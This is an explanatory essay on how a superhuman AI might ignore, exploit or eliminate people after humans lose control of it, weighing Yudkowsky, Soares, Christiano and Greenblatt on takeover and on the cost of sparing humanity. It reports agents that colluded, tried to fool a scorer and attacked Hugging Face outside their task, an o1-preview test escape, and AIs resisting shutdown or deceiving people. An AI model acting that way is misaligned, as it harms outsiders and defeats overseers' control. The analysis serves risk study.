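# How a superhuman AI might treat humanity after control is lost: ignoring, exploiting or eliminating people

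## The three classes and the outcomes they are meant to predict

Artificial intelligence (AI) may one day outperform people at nearly every task that matters for gaining and keeping power. If such a system escaped human control, humanity's fate would depend largely on whether people were irrelevant to its goals, useful for them or a threat to them. On the simplest reading, the AI would ignore people in the first case, exploit them in the second and eliminate them in the third. Nobody has observed a superhuman AI outside human control, so the case for and against this classification consists mostly of argument and expert judgement.

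"Superhuman AI" here means an AI, or a group of AIs, far more capable than people at nearly all those power-relevant tasks. "Loss of control" means the point after which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down the AI, whether this happens suddenly or gradually. A takeover is a narrower case, in which AIs seize effectively all power against the wishes of their developers and of humanity. Other writers use "loss of control" for earlier stages. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the term as soon as developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats control as a matter of degree, so people can lose some of it to AI far below the superhuman level.

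Losing control of an AI is not in itself a catastrophe. According to *On Controllability of AI* (2020), it means only that people are no longer in charge. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of the research, compares it to computer viruses, which have long spread in large numbers and almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. The review also says that researchers have described the pathways from loss of control to catastrophe only in general terms. The three classes are one attempt to describe those pathways in more detail.

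### Irrelevant, useful, threatening

People are irrelevant to an AI that gains nothing from them and does not expect them to obstruct it. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, gives the example of builders who destroy an anthill while laying a motorway. The builders neither want anything from the ants nor fear them, but the ants die because they live where the road is going.

People are useful to an AI if it gains from having them. Farmed pigs are the animal parallel. Eden remarks that people keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, not because they want to enslave the species. Being useful has kept pigs numerous, but it has not made them comfortable. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum about artificial general intelligence (AGI), raises the possibility that an AI would spare people, or keep them as people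 keep bees, just because they might be useful later.

People are threatening to an AI that expects them to obstruct it. The obvious example is an operator who can shut it down. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), which collects statements of risk from earlier literature, includes the argument that an AI with a goal of self-preservation would resist shutdown and so come into immediate conflict with anyone who attempted it.

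Words like "expects" and "wants" are easy to misread when applied to an AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a system needs neither consciousness nor hostility to do great harm, and that psychological descriptions can obscure the causal question. For the three classes, that question is whether having living people around would help the AI achieve its goals, hinder it because of what those people might do, or make little difference.

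"Irrelevant" has to mean that the AI has no stake in whether people are there. If it meant "of no moral concern to the AI", it would also cover the other two classes. Eden uses both the anthill and the pig farm to illustrate human indifference to the welfare of less intelligent species, but a farmer who is indifferent to a pig's welfare can still care a great deal about having the pig. An AI that killed people as a precaution could be just as indifferent to their welfare.

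### Goal independence and instrumental reasons

Classifying how a superhuman AI might treat people is useful because great intelligence may not bring goodwill. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that it does not. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's central argument hosted by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, gives his "orthogonality thesis" as the claim that cognitive abilities are largely independent of a system's final goals (what it pursues for its own sake) and do not determine them.

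Bostrom's standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser. In a 2003 passage that Eden reproduces, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing a goal system and create a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. It converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (Menezes, 2016) recounts an earlier version credited to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an AI with the goal of solving the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, turns the solar system into a computer to do it. Minsky's version is more instructive because many people would applaud its goal, which shows that the danger doesn't come from the goal being silly.

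Goal independence is a thesis about what is possible, and it does not establish how often training real systems would produce a goal that leaves people out. Bostrom relies on a further premise, the "instrumental convergence thesis", to explain why an AI with an odd goal would interfere with anyone.

An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it helps with another goal. Whether an AI's final goal is making paperclips or proving theorems, more energy, matter and computing power make success more likely. Staying switched on also helps, because a machine that is off can't pursue its goal. So does keeping the goal as it is, because a system with a new goal would stop working towards the old one. Bostrom therefore expects an AI to resist attempts to change its final goals once it is running, according to Reason magazine's review of the book, *Artificial Intelligence*.

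Each of these reasons involves people. They occupy land and consume energy that the AI could put to other uses. They can cut its power or rewrite its goal. They can also work, so the AI could use them to pursue that goal. The same reasoning therefore leads to all three classes, and which one applies depends on the AI's situation. The Karlsruhe reconstruction also includes the premise that a superintelligence would have the cognitive and physical means to bring any resource on Earth, including people, under its control. Bostrom concludes from these premises that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which an AI keeps improving itself.

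Sienicki and Sienicki accept only a conditional version of the argument that an AI will seize resources because they would help it. In their view, resources, continued operation and freedom of action could acquire instrumental value, depending on the system and the constraints under which it runs, but it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention. Eden similarly limits an early form of the argument, which Steve Omohundro published in 2008, to AIs that improve themselves and maximise a measure of utility, under particular circumstances such as free-market competition. There can also be instrumental reasons to spare people, and Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021), which is addressed to an unfriendly AI, offers several against exterminating humanity. The argument still suggests that an AI with a goal that leaves people out would have some reason to take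 resources and remove obstacles, though such an AI might have stronger reasons not to.

### Where the scheme comes from

The best-known sentence on the subject predates *Superintelligence*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, wrote in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that a superhuman AI neither hates nor loves people, but they are "made out of atoms that it can use for something else". The popular version of the line ("does not hate you, nor does it love you") differs slightly from the printed one. A draft of the chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, is dated 31 August 2006.

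In Yudkowsky's chapter, the remark is about a specific kind of AI, though it sounds like a claim about every powerful AI when quoted alone. This AI already has molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things at the scale of molecules) or something equally fast, and it can rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. Such a rearrangement would kill people unless the AI considered its effect on them when choosing it. People are irrelevant to this AI in the strict sense, since they have nothing it needs apart from atoms and don't have to obstruct it to be killed.

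Bostrom considered obstruction alongside resource use, observing in *Superintelligence* that humans may be threats to a superhuman AI and are in any case physical resources. Bates (2016), a blogger summarising the book, describes the paperclip machine as seeking unlimited physical resources and eliminating potential threats, including the people likely to try to stop it.

The idea that an AI might want people alive has a less distinguished history. In the film *The Matrix*, machines farm human bodies for electricity. Eden dismisses this plot, noting that a human body generates about as much electricity as a potato and needs far more upkeep. There are better versions of the idea, and writers who expect the worst do respond to it. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, concedes that people are useful for many things but argues that they are seldom the best solution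 to any of them.

No single founding text for the threefold scheme has come to light. It shouldn't be credited to Yudkowsky or Bostrom, since neither sets out these three classes in the passages that people cite. Singularity Weblog's *How Humanity Might Co-Exist with Artificial Superintelligence*, a piece of popular writing, comes close. It lists extermination, harvesting for resources and lethal indifference as things people fear, but doesn't turn them into a system. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, sorts AIs by their intentions towards people. A superintelligence could be malicious or actively benevolent, or it could ignore biological creatures, which he thinks is perhaps likelier. The threefold scheme is instead based on what people can do for or against an AI, so it leaves out malice and benevolence, which are final goals. The scheme seems to have been distilled from scattered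 remarks, which may be why its terms are so loose.

### Using matter and using living people

"Resource" is the loosest of those terms. When Bostrom calls humans physical resources, or a blogger writes about harvesting them, the word covers two situations that lead to opposite predictions.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes one use of the human world that requires no living humans and one that does. In the first, AIs in need of computing power could cover the Earth with data centres, levelling cities in the process, and cities are also rich stores of building material. In the second, AI-made content and interaction are so compelling that they exploit human weaknesses and direct human energy towards goals useful to the AIs.

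Such cases can be sorted by asking whether the AI would still benefit if every human being died. If it would, it is using matter or habitat, and the case belongs under "irrelevant", because the people as such contribute nothing. Otherwise it is using living people, and the case belongs under "useful". Two of Eden's animals illustrate the difference. Hunters wanted the sea mink's pelt, which they could take from a dead animal, and they drove the species to extinction without intending to. Pig farmers want meat, but they need living pigs to breed the next generation, so the pig is in no danger of dying out.

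An AI that needs living people has a reason to prevent their extinction, whereas one that wants matter has a reason to displace or kill people whenever they occupy something valuable. Yudkowsky's argument that an AI could use the atoms people are made of predicts death, so classifying it under "useful" would mistake it for a prediction of survival.

The test also helps avoid confusing obstacles with threats. People who occupy land that an AI could use are in its way, as the ants are in the way of the motorway, but they belong under "threatening" only if the AI expects them to resist.

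### What to settle before classifying

Whether an AI would find people useful depends on which AI it is, the time and the circumstances. Four facts matter most, including how quickly people lose control. In his chapter, Yudkowsky explains the case for a sudden loss by analogy with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. Each generation of neutrons produced 1.0006 times as many in the next, so the intensity doubled every two minutes. With a factor of 0.9994, the reaction would have died away. If each improvement an AI makes to itself triggers slightly more than one further improvement on average, its ability could leap in the same way, and people might have no time to become a threat. Yudkowsky gives no measured value of this factor for an AI, so the analogy shows how a leap could happen but not how likely it is.

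Control can also be lost gradually. The 2026 assessment of the empirical evidence adopts the *International AI Safety Report*'s distinction between active loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight, and passive loss, in which people hand important decisions to AI because of competitive pressure or strong trust. During a passive loss, people go on working, voting and owning things for years. They could be useful to the AIs for most of that time, and could be a threat whenever they considered taking the decisions back.

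The number of AIs also matters. Yudkowsky describes a first-mover effect, in which the outcome depends mainly on the makeup of the first mind to cross some key threshold. There is then only one set of goals to consider. He also considers a world of many AIs at roughly the level of human genius, which he compares to a conflict between nations. The AIs might win a war and wipe people out, or they might dominate the world economically and leave people alive without a say in the future. People in such a world could be useful to one AI and a threat to its rival, so no single class would describe their position.

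Which class people fall into also depends on the AI's power. An AI on the level of a human genius has to contend with armies, police and power switches, and it needs helpers. Yudkowsky argues that once it has fast infrastructure of its own, it has no need for robot armies, blackmail or economic coercion. *On Controllability of AI* similarly argues that if people and an AI shared control, the people would have nothing of value to contribute once the AI became superintelligent. If both claims hold, people move from the useful and threatening classes into the irrelevant one as the AI grows more powerful. Both claims rest on imagined capabilities, and the nanotechnology behind the first is still hypothetical.

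The last thing to specify is the time span, because an AI's need for people could change quickly. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that orders custom proteins from online laboratories and uses money, blackmail or deception to get at least one person to mix the vials. The mixture forms a primitive nanosystem, which builds better ones. In this scenario, which he stresses he simply made up, the process takes about a week. The AI needs at least one person at the start of that week but nobody by the end.

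A usable classification is specific enough that people can argue about it and find evidence for and against it, such as "For the first year after a gradual loss of control, people are useful to a group of AIs that cannot yet run their own supply chains."

### The endpoints

The classes describe an AI's stance towards people. The outcomes for people are a separate matter and need defining just as much. Sienicki and Sienicki give the most careful recent definitions, which distinguish three endpoints.

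Extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A catastrophe that killed billions would not count if anyone survived, and a population that could no longer reproduce would not be extinct until its last member died. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain how everyone would die. People live all over the world, and some depend much less than others on modern infrastructure, so the collapse of every global institution would not cause extinction unless something else killed the survivors.

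Irreversible civilisational collapse means the permanent loss of the capacity to preserve or restore a viable human civilisation, though people may survive. Sienicki and Sienicki set no numerical threshold. Recovery need not recreate today's institutions or technology, and a collapse that lasts for centuries is still reversible if the survivors could eventually rebuild.

Permanent disempowerment means that humanity loses meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic way to regain it. People might remain numerous and materially prosperous. Delegating decisions to machines is not disempowerment as long as people can revoke the arrangement.

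These endpoints can overlap, and any of them can be reached without passing through the others. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore describe a state of the world by three quantities rather than a single scale of damage: biological survival (S), civilisational capacity (C) and human agency (H). H runs from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). Nobody has calibrated such a scale, so the numbers only indicate direction. The three values at a given moment also cannot show whether a loss is permanent, which requires a separate argument about why recovery is out of reach.

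Two further outcomes matter for judging what an AI would do to people, and the first is mass death with survivors. A critic of Bostrom, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), thinks it much more likely that a substantial portion of humanity would die than that everyone would. Sienicki and Sienicki classify such an event by whether the survivors keep, or can regain, their civilisation and their say in it, rather than treating it as a separate endpoint. A forecast that reports only the chance of extinction leaves out the deaths in such an event.

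The other outcome is captive survival, in which an AI keeps people alive under conditions that it sets. S is above zero and H is at or near zero. If the arrangement is permanent, it counts as disempowerment, whether people live well or badly. At worst, they could suffer on an enormous scale, which may be worse than extinction. Researchers call the risk of such suffering an s-risk.

Class and endpoint are separate questions, because each class is compatible with death and with survival:

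| What people are to the AI | How they could die | How they could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Mining, industry or waste heat makes their habitat unliveable | The AI builds elsewhere, or sparing people costs it too little to matter |
| Useful | The AI keeps only the few it needs, and none once machines do the work better | The AI keeps people for their labour, their knowledge or some later use |
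| Threatening | The AI kills them before they can act | The AI disarms, watches or confines them |

The table lists possible outcomes without their likelihoods. Even in the survival column, people have nearly always lost their influence already, because AIs hold effectively all power after a takeover. If that never changes, humanity is permanently disempowered whichever row applies. The class can still help predict whether people live, how many of them, and on what terms. An AI has at least some reason to treat useful or threatening people in a particular way, but it has no such reason with irrelevant people. Their survival depends on where its projects happen to expand and how much it would have to give up to leave them room.

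## Would an AI that ignores people leave them alive?

Many wild animals get by even though people ignore them. Many people hope that humanity would do as well alongside a superhuman AI, especially since the AI would have the rest of the solar system to use. The most persistent critics of this hope are Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns against building superhuman AI.

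### The argument from indifference

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, set out to explain why an AI that was truly indifferent to people would destroy them. He and Yudkowsky made the fuller case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and in its long online supplement. One of the points that they call central on the supplement's page *Resources for Chapter 5* is that an AI is unlikely to care about people even a little. Put step by step, the argument runs like this:

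1. The AI has some goal that more energy, more matter or an earlier start would serve.
2. After loss of control, nobody can stop it from pursuing that goal.
3. It therefore expands its industry, beginning on Earth, because that is where it is.
4. If the expansion goes far enough, it takes away something that people need to live.
5. The AI could avoid this only by giving something up, and it attaches no value to people, so it gives nothing up.

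On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people "tend to die as a side effect".

The simplest way for industry to kill people is by ruining their habitat. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who wrote a long reply to Soares's post, thinks the by-products of rapid industrialisation are a more important and more intuitively plausible danger than anything the AI might do to the Sun.

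A rough calculation supports him. Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, which Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, while the planet absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, six thousand times as much. Because radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, increasing energy use a hundredfold would warm the planet by only about 1°C, assuming the extra energy came from fusion, fission or another source beyond the sunlight Earth already absorbs. A thousandfold increase would warm it by about 11°C. If industry gave off as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun, the warming would exceed 50°C.

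These are the temperatures at which the planet would settle, and they leave out greenhouse gases and feedbacks. The oceans would delay the warming, possibly by years. But an industry that doubled every month would pass the hundredfold mark in seven months, the thousandfold mark in ten and the Sun's own contribution in thirteen. An AI that stopped at the thousandfold mark would probably cause mass death and leave survivors in the coolest places. Heat alone would cause extinction only if the AI kept going, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect it would. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page of the supplement, they imagine an AI that boils off the oceans as coolant for its computers and turns the planet's matter into probes bound for other stars.

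An AI that ignores people could also cut off their sunlight by building a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. If the collectors completely surrounded the Sun inside Earth's orbit, Earth would go dark and freeze. Soares points out that this would be fatal even if the AI never touched anyone's body.

Soares also describes living matter as fuel. He recalls, from an old calculation he says he hasn't redone for years, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. By that figure, burning every forest and animal on Earth would give the AI as much energy as the planet receives from the Sun in ten days. An AI that had enclosed the Sun would collect the same amount in less than half a millisecond. Fuel is therefore a weak motive, except perhaps during an early burst of growth, and Christiano calls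 it a rounding error beside the effects of developing at full speed.

Soares and his critics agree on more of this than the heated debate suggests. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agrees in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that if AIs held effectively all power and had no motive to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. Soares told his critics that his post wasn't meant to show that an AI would be indifferent, only what would follow if it were. They therefore disagree mainly about whether a real AI would give human survival no weight at all, which matters so much because sparing people might take very little of an AI's resources.

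### What it would cost to spare people

Christiano complained that Soares had not put a number on how much an AI would gain by killing people. His own guess was between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources. The main disadvantage of sparing people is delay. Developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, so an AI that kept Earth liveable would have to hold back its industry there and wait for its growth in space. Christiano guessed that this would set it back by something closer to a month than a year. In the much faster takeoff that he associates with MIRI, he thought the delay would be hours or days, presumably because the AI would need Earth's surface for a shorter time.

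Greenblatt arrived at similar figures. He thinks keeping physical humans alive would probably slow industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach because of this delay.

An AI can lose so little by waiting a month because the resources are spread over the reachable universe and over billions of years. Cosmic expansion gradually carries galaxies out of reach, so an AI that sets off later reaches fewer of them. If, as a crude approximation, these losses are spread evenly over ten billion years, a month's delay reduces the total by one part in 120 billion, and a year's delay by one part in ten billion. Greenblatt's bound would then hold by a wide margin.

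The resources an AI would need to spare people depend on what kind of life it leaves them. Greenblatt thinks that preserving Earth's environment would take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, but more than keeping people alive in a shelter while the AI boiled the oceans around them. Scanning people's brains and running them as software ("uploads") would take the least, perhaps a trillionth or less. He counts uploading as survival if the person consents or would accept it on reflection. Humanity would be extinct under Sienicki and Sienicki's biological definition if only uploads remained, so anyone who quotes the trillionth figure needs to say that it refers to uploads.

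All of these figures are guesses. Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, and Christiano says the length of the delay depends heavily on how the takeoff unfolds. Neither derives the estimate of a month from a model of how an AI's industry would grow. But the conclusion that the share is small doesn't depend on precise figures. If the delay were ten years, the crude calculation above would still put the share lost at one part in a billion.

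A delay that loses a tiny fraction of the stars an AI could reach may still lose a very large number of them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay, puts the number of galaxies that can be colonised at about four billion. If each had a hundred billion stars, and a month's delay lost one part in 120 billion of the total, the AI would lose about three billion stars. An AI prepared to give people a fixed fraction of whatever it owns would hardly notice, but one that valued human survival at a fixed amount, such as what it could do with a thousand stars, would not accept the delay.

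### Why a low price does not help if the AI gives people no weight

Let *c* be the share of its resources that an AI would lose by sparing people, and *w* the largest share it would give up for their survival. The AI spares them if *w* is greater than *c*. If *c* is one part in a billion, a *w* of one part in a hundred million is enough. The smaller *c* is, the less the AI has to care about people to spare them, but if *w* is exactly zero, it does not spare them for any *c* above zero, however small.

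Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people don't do things just because they can afford to. Almost nobody keeps a pile of forty-one stones at home or gives surplus sugar to the nearest anthill, though either would cost next to nothing. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, they note that the horse population fell by more than 80 per cent from its peak around 1910, and that the remaining horses are there because they stayed useful or because somebody likes them. An AI that found people useless and felt nothing for them would have neither reason to keep them alive.

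Sunlight is a good example because we can calculate the fraction that Earth receives. By the time the light reaches Earth, it has spread over a sphere of radius *d*, about 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, with an area of 4π*d*². Earth intercepts a disc of that light with radius *r*, about 6.4 × 10⁶ metres, and area π*r*². Earth therefore receives (*r*/2*d*)² of the Sun's output, about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. Some optimists conclude that no AI would bother to take Earth's share.

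Yudkowsky answered them in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). The billionaire Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion at the time, and 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that, the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, is $77. Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he would never miss it. Leaving a hole in a Dyson sphere would likewise make an AI slightly worse at everything else it was trying to do, and it would have a reason to leave one facing Earth only if it cared about something there.

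Many readers objected that Arnault does spend money on other people. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant something much narrower. Arnault could buy a $77 biscuit if he wanted one, but his desire for it would explain the purchase far better than his $170 billion would. If he instead spent $77 at a time on random things, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion purchases and would probably never have bought any given item, such as the biscuit.

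This argument answers the claim that the solar system is too big for an AI to want Earth's share, but it is much weaker as a forecast. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most human societies would gladly pay more than that for many odd purposes, including kindness to fictional characters and respect for gods they don't believe in. People also have a closer connection to an AI than an arbitrary object would, because they built it and it has dealt with them. The size of the Sun has no bearing on whether that would make an AI care about people even slightly, and so lift *w* above zero.

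The 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ figure also understates what a working gap would require. Collectors that orbit closer to the Sun than Earth does move faster than Earth, so a gap wouldn't stay lined up with the planet on its own. Yudkowsky and Soares add that infrared radiation from the collectors would cook Earth unless the AI aimed it carefully. If the collectors hovered instead of orbiting, the AI could leave a permanent band open along the plane of Earth's orbit, but that band would take up about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere, nearly a hundred thousand times as much as the moving gap. Feeding people directly would take far less energy than leaving either gap. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about one two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. That figure excludes the energy lost in growing food and everything else needed to make a place habitable.

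An AI would have to build a great deal of industry before it could capture a noticeable share of the Sun's output, so people could die of heat long before a Dyson sphere threatened them. The month of delay is therefore more relevant than the lost sunlight to whether people survive the first years.

### Harm to outsiders by existing AI agents

AI systems have already harmed outsiders in pursuit of a task. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated why in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which the AI evaluation organisation METR published on 26 August.

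The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to break into a piece of software through a specified vulnerability and bring back a "flag", data proving that the break-in worked. Some tasks were impossible because the vulnerability couldn't be exploited. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to message each other through a shared software repository. Within hours, they worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks. They also believed, wrongly, that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face in search of clues.

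Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answer keys. The agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks and went ahead. Nothing in this account suggests a grudge against Hugging Face. As in the anthill story, outsiders suffered for a goal that had nothing to do with them, though the builders in that story don't attack the ants on purpose. The agents attacked Hugging Face deliberately because they thought its systems held useful information, but the company's staff were irrelevant to them.

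The finding about motive is tentative. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, inferred motives largely from the agents' written reasoning, and had to delegate much of the analysis of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents that were often unreliable. The agents under investigation also didn't all behave alike, and a comment on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* points to one that refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious.

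The incident is weak evidence about how a superhuman AI would behave. It shows that a system can knowingly harm a third party for something as minor as a test score, so the pattern doesn't depend on thought experiments about paperclips. But the agents were far from superhuman, and they were working on a hacking test in which breaking into things was the assignment. They damaged an outsider's computer security and never had to choose between a small loss to themselves and a human life. Their behaviour therefore gives no estimate of *w*. It could be zero even for human survival, or the same agents might give up a good deal to avoid killing anyone.

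### When sparing people becomes expensive

The estimates of a billionth or less assume an AI that is almost perfectly patient. Economists describe impatience with a discount rate, the percentage of its value that something loses for each year of waiting. At a yearly rate of *r*, postponing everything by *t* years loses a share 1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ᵗ of its value. At 5 per cent, an ordinary rate for a human investor, a month's delay loses about 0.4 per cent, which is four million times as much as a billionth.

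| Yearly discount rate | One day's delay costs | One month's delay costs | One year's delay costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (only lost galaxies count) | 1 part in 3.7 trillion | 1 in 120 billion | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.0012% | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 83,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 37,000 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 100 |
| 5% | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 21 |

The top row again spreads losses evenly over ten billion years. Greenblatt's danger threshold for very weak motives is a loss of about one part in a million from a month's delay, which an AI reaches with a discount rate of only 0.0012 per cent a year. Human discount rates are thousands of times higher. Even an AI that isn't impatient in the ordinary sense would treat delay much as the third row describes if it expected a 1 per cent chance each year that something would permanently end its projects.

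Greenblatt argues that an impatient AI has less to gain from a takeover, since much of the benefit lies in the far future, and that it should be more willing to accept a deal that benefits it now. Impatience would therefore make takeovers less likely, but more lethal if they happened.

Competition between AIs has a similar effect, even if every one of them is patient. Suppose that two AIs of equal size double their industry every week, and that one of them loses four weeks because it keeps Earth liveable. When it resumes growing, its rival is sixteen times larger. If they then claim new resources in proportion to their size, the AI that waited gets one seventeenth of the total instead of half. It has lost most of its share, although the two together have lost almost nothing, since the resources are still there a month later. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict, in which AIs have to develop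 fast or seize resources from people to win, is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. He considers it more likely than an AI killing people for their resources simply because it doesn't care about them.

Soares doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. Even if there were several AIs, a bargain could remove the pressure to race. If they all agreed to the same one-month delay, none would fall behind. Greenblatt therefore thinks a race would be fatal only if the AIs can't coordinate and caution would lose each of them a substantial part of what it could win. But as one commenter on Soares's post pointed out, AIs that were all indifferent to people could peacefully divide up the solar system and leave nothing for humans. A bargain helps people only if at least one of the AIs wants them to live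 and can make the others take that into account.

Two further circumstances could make an AI less likely to keep people alive. It may want Earth in particular, as in Christiano's example of an AI that cares about turning this planet into a giant data centre, a goal it could not meet by using other planets instead. The AI may also be slightly motivated to keep people alive but never act on it, which Greenblatt thinks is plausible but unlikely. He notes that people and organisations are bad at acting on very small wishes that have little to do with the rest of their work, even when these need very few resources, because each one takes attention and organisation.

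Impatience, rivalry and inattention matter only if an AI has some motive, however weak, to spare people. An AI with no such motive (*w* = 0) lets them die regardless, unless its plans happen to leave them room to survive.

### Ways for people to survive an indifferent AI

The AI might leave Earth, which is in some respects a poor place for machines because of its weather, corrosive air and strong gravity. Lifting one kilogram clear of the planet takes at least 63 megajoules, while lifting the same mass off a small asteroid takes hardly any energy. An AI that could build in either place might do most of its building in space.

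Soares replies that the AI can take resources both on Earth and elsewhere. However much energy and matter there is in space, Earth's are still worth taking as long as the AI gains more from them than it uses up in taking them. The AI also starts with Earth's mines, power stations and factories, so its early growth is likely to happen among people. They would survive its departure by luck only if its heavy industry moved off the planet before the waste heat became lethal, which on the figures above means within about ten doublings. The AI would then also have to leave the solar system without using most of the Sun, or people who had escaped the heat would freeze. An indifferent AI might follow this path if it happened to be the fastest, but it wouldn't accept even a day's delay to do so.

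An AI might also have no wish to expand if it could satisfy its goals with, say, the output of one power station. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many goals would still want more resources if even one of those goals had no limit. A diver wants a limited amount of oxygen, for example, but may want wealth or a better world without limit. If an AI had a hundred goals and ninety-nine were easy to satisfy, it would use the rest of the universe for the last one. Even a single modest goal can absorb endless resources if the AI is never quite sure that it has succeeded. In their example, an AI that wants one particular car to be red can go on checking the paint and building defences around the car for ever.

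This argument assumes that the AI would pursue any improvement, however slight, and have no reason to hold back. An AI could instead prefer to avoid effort, or stop at "good enough". Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Can we just make it lazy?* that a lazy AI might find it easiest to build a hard-working one to do its job. This is a real problem, but it shows only that laziness doesn't guarantee restraint. Nobody knows how often training would produce an AI with a boundless goal.

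Selection by developers is a more practical reason to doubt that AIs will avoid expanding. Yudkowsky writes that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would regard that as a failure and build another. An AI that ignored people would have no particular reason to stop them. Companies also train for persistence because customers pay for it. As early evidence, he cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1-preview in which the target program failed to start because of a fault in the test setup. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface, and used it to launch a new copy of the target with a command that printed the answer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face two years later kept at an impossible task with far greater ingenuity. Both cases show persistence at an assigned task, but neither shows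 a wish to acquire resources without limit.

People could die even if most AIs have modest goals. Greenblatt notes that if several AIs hold power and even some of them want a fast industrial expansion, it will happen unless the others coordinate with them or fight them. If they don't, a single expansionist AI is enough to make the planet unliveable. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, by his colleagues at Redwood Research, recommends giving AIs what they want when it takes few resources to provide, as a way to keep them cooperative. But it warns that there would still be a high risk of such AIs taking control once they were vastly more powerful than humanity. A goal that is modest by the standards of an AI that has taken over can also be enormous by human ones. For example, an AI satisfied with a few solar systems would probably start with ours.

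The last hope is that the AI needs the biosphere. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* points out that people protect bees because they need them for pollination. An AI might likewise depend on a stable climate, on fresh water for cooling or on materials that only living things produce efficiently. It would then limit its industry to protect what it needs, and people would benefit along with the rest of life on Earth.

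People would benefit only as bystanders, however. Bees do the pollinating themselves, whereas forests and rivers would carry on without human help, often in better condition. An AI that needed the biosphere would still have no need for the people living in it, and it might displace them wherever their farms and cities interfered with what it needed. The protection would also end once machines could supply the same things more efficiently, which might not take a superhuman AI long. To be safe in the way that bees are, people would have to supply something themselves that the AI couldn't get more efficiently elsewhere.

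## Would an AI keep people because they are useful?

Every AI today depends on people to mine copper, run power stations, make chips and replace failed parts. An AI that killed everyone before it had machines to do this work would soon stop running, so people would almost certainly be useful to it at first. Whether that would protect them for long depends on what else they could offer the AI, and whether it is worth more to the AI than the food, land and energy they use.

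### What people could offer

In his message to an unfriendly AI, Turchin lists many uses for people, including as workers. Human bodies repair and reproduce themselves, and a brain does complex computation on very little energy, so an early AI might employ people in factories or even use their brains as a computer. He suggests sorting rubbish as suitable work, though he admits that nanotechnology could do it more cheaply.

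An AI that hasn't yet openly taken control has other uses for people. They can sign contracts, hold public office, own companies and vouch for it. In Yudkowsky's hypothetical takeover, an AI needs one person, paid or tricked, to mix proteins for it. To stay hidden, the AI also has to keep life looking normal, so it has a reason not to harm people in large numbers until it no longer needs their trust.

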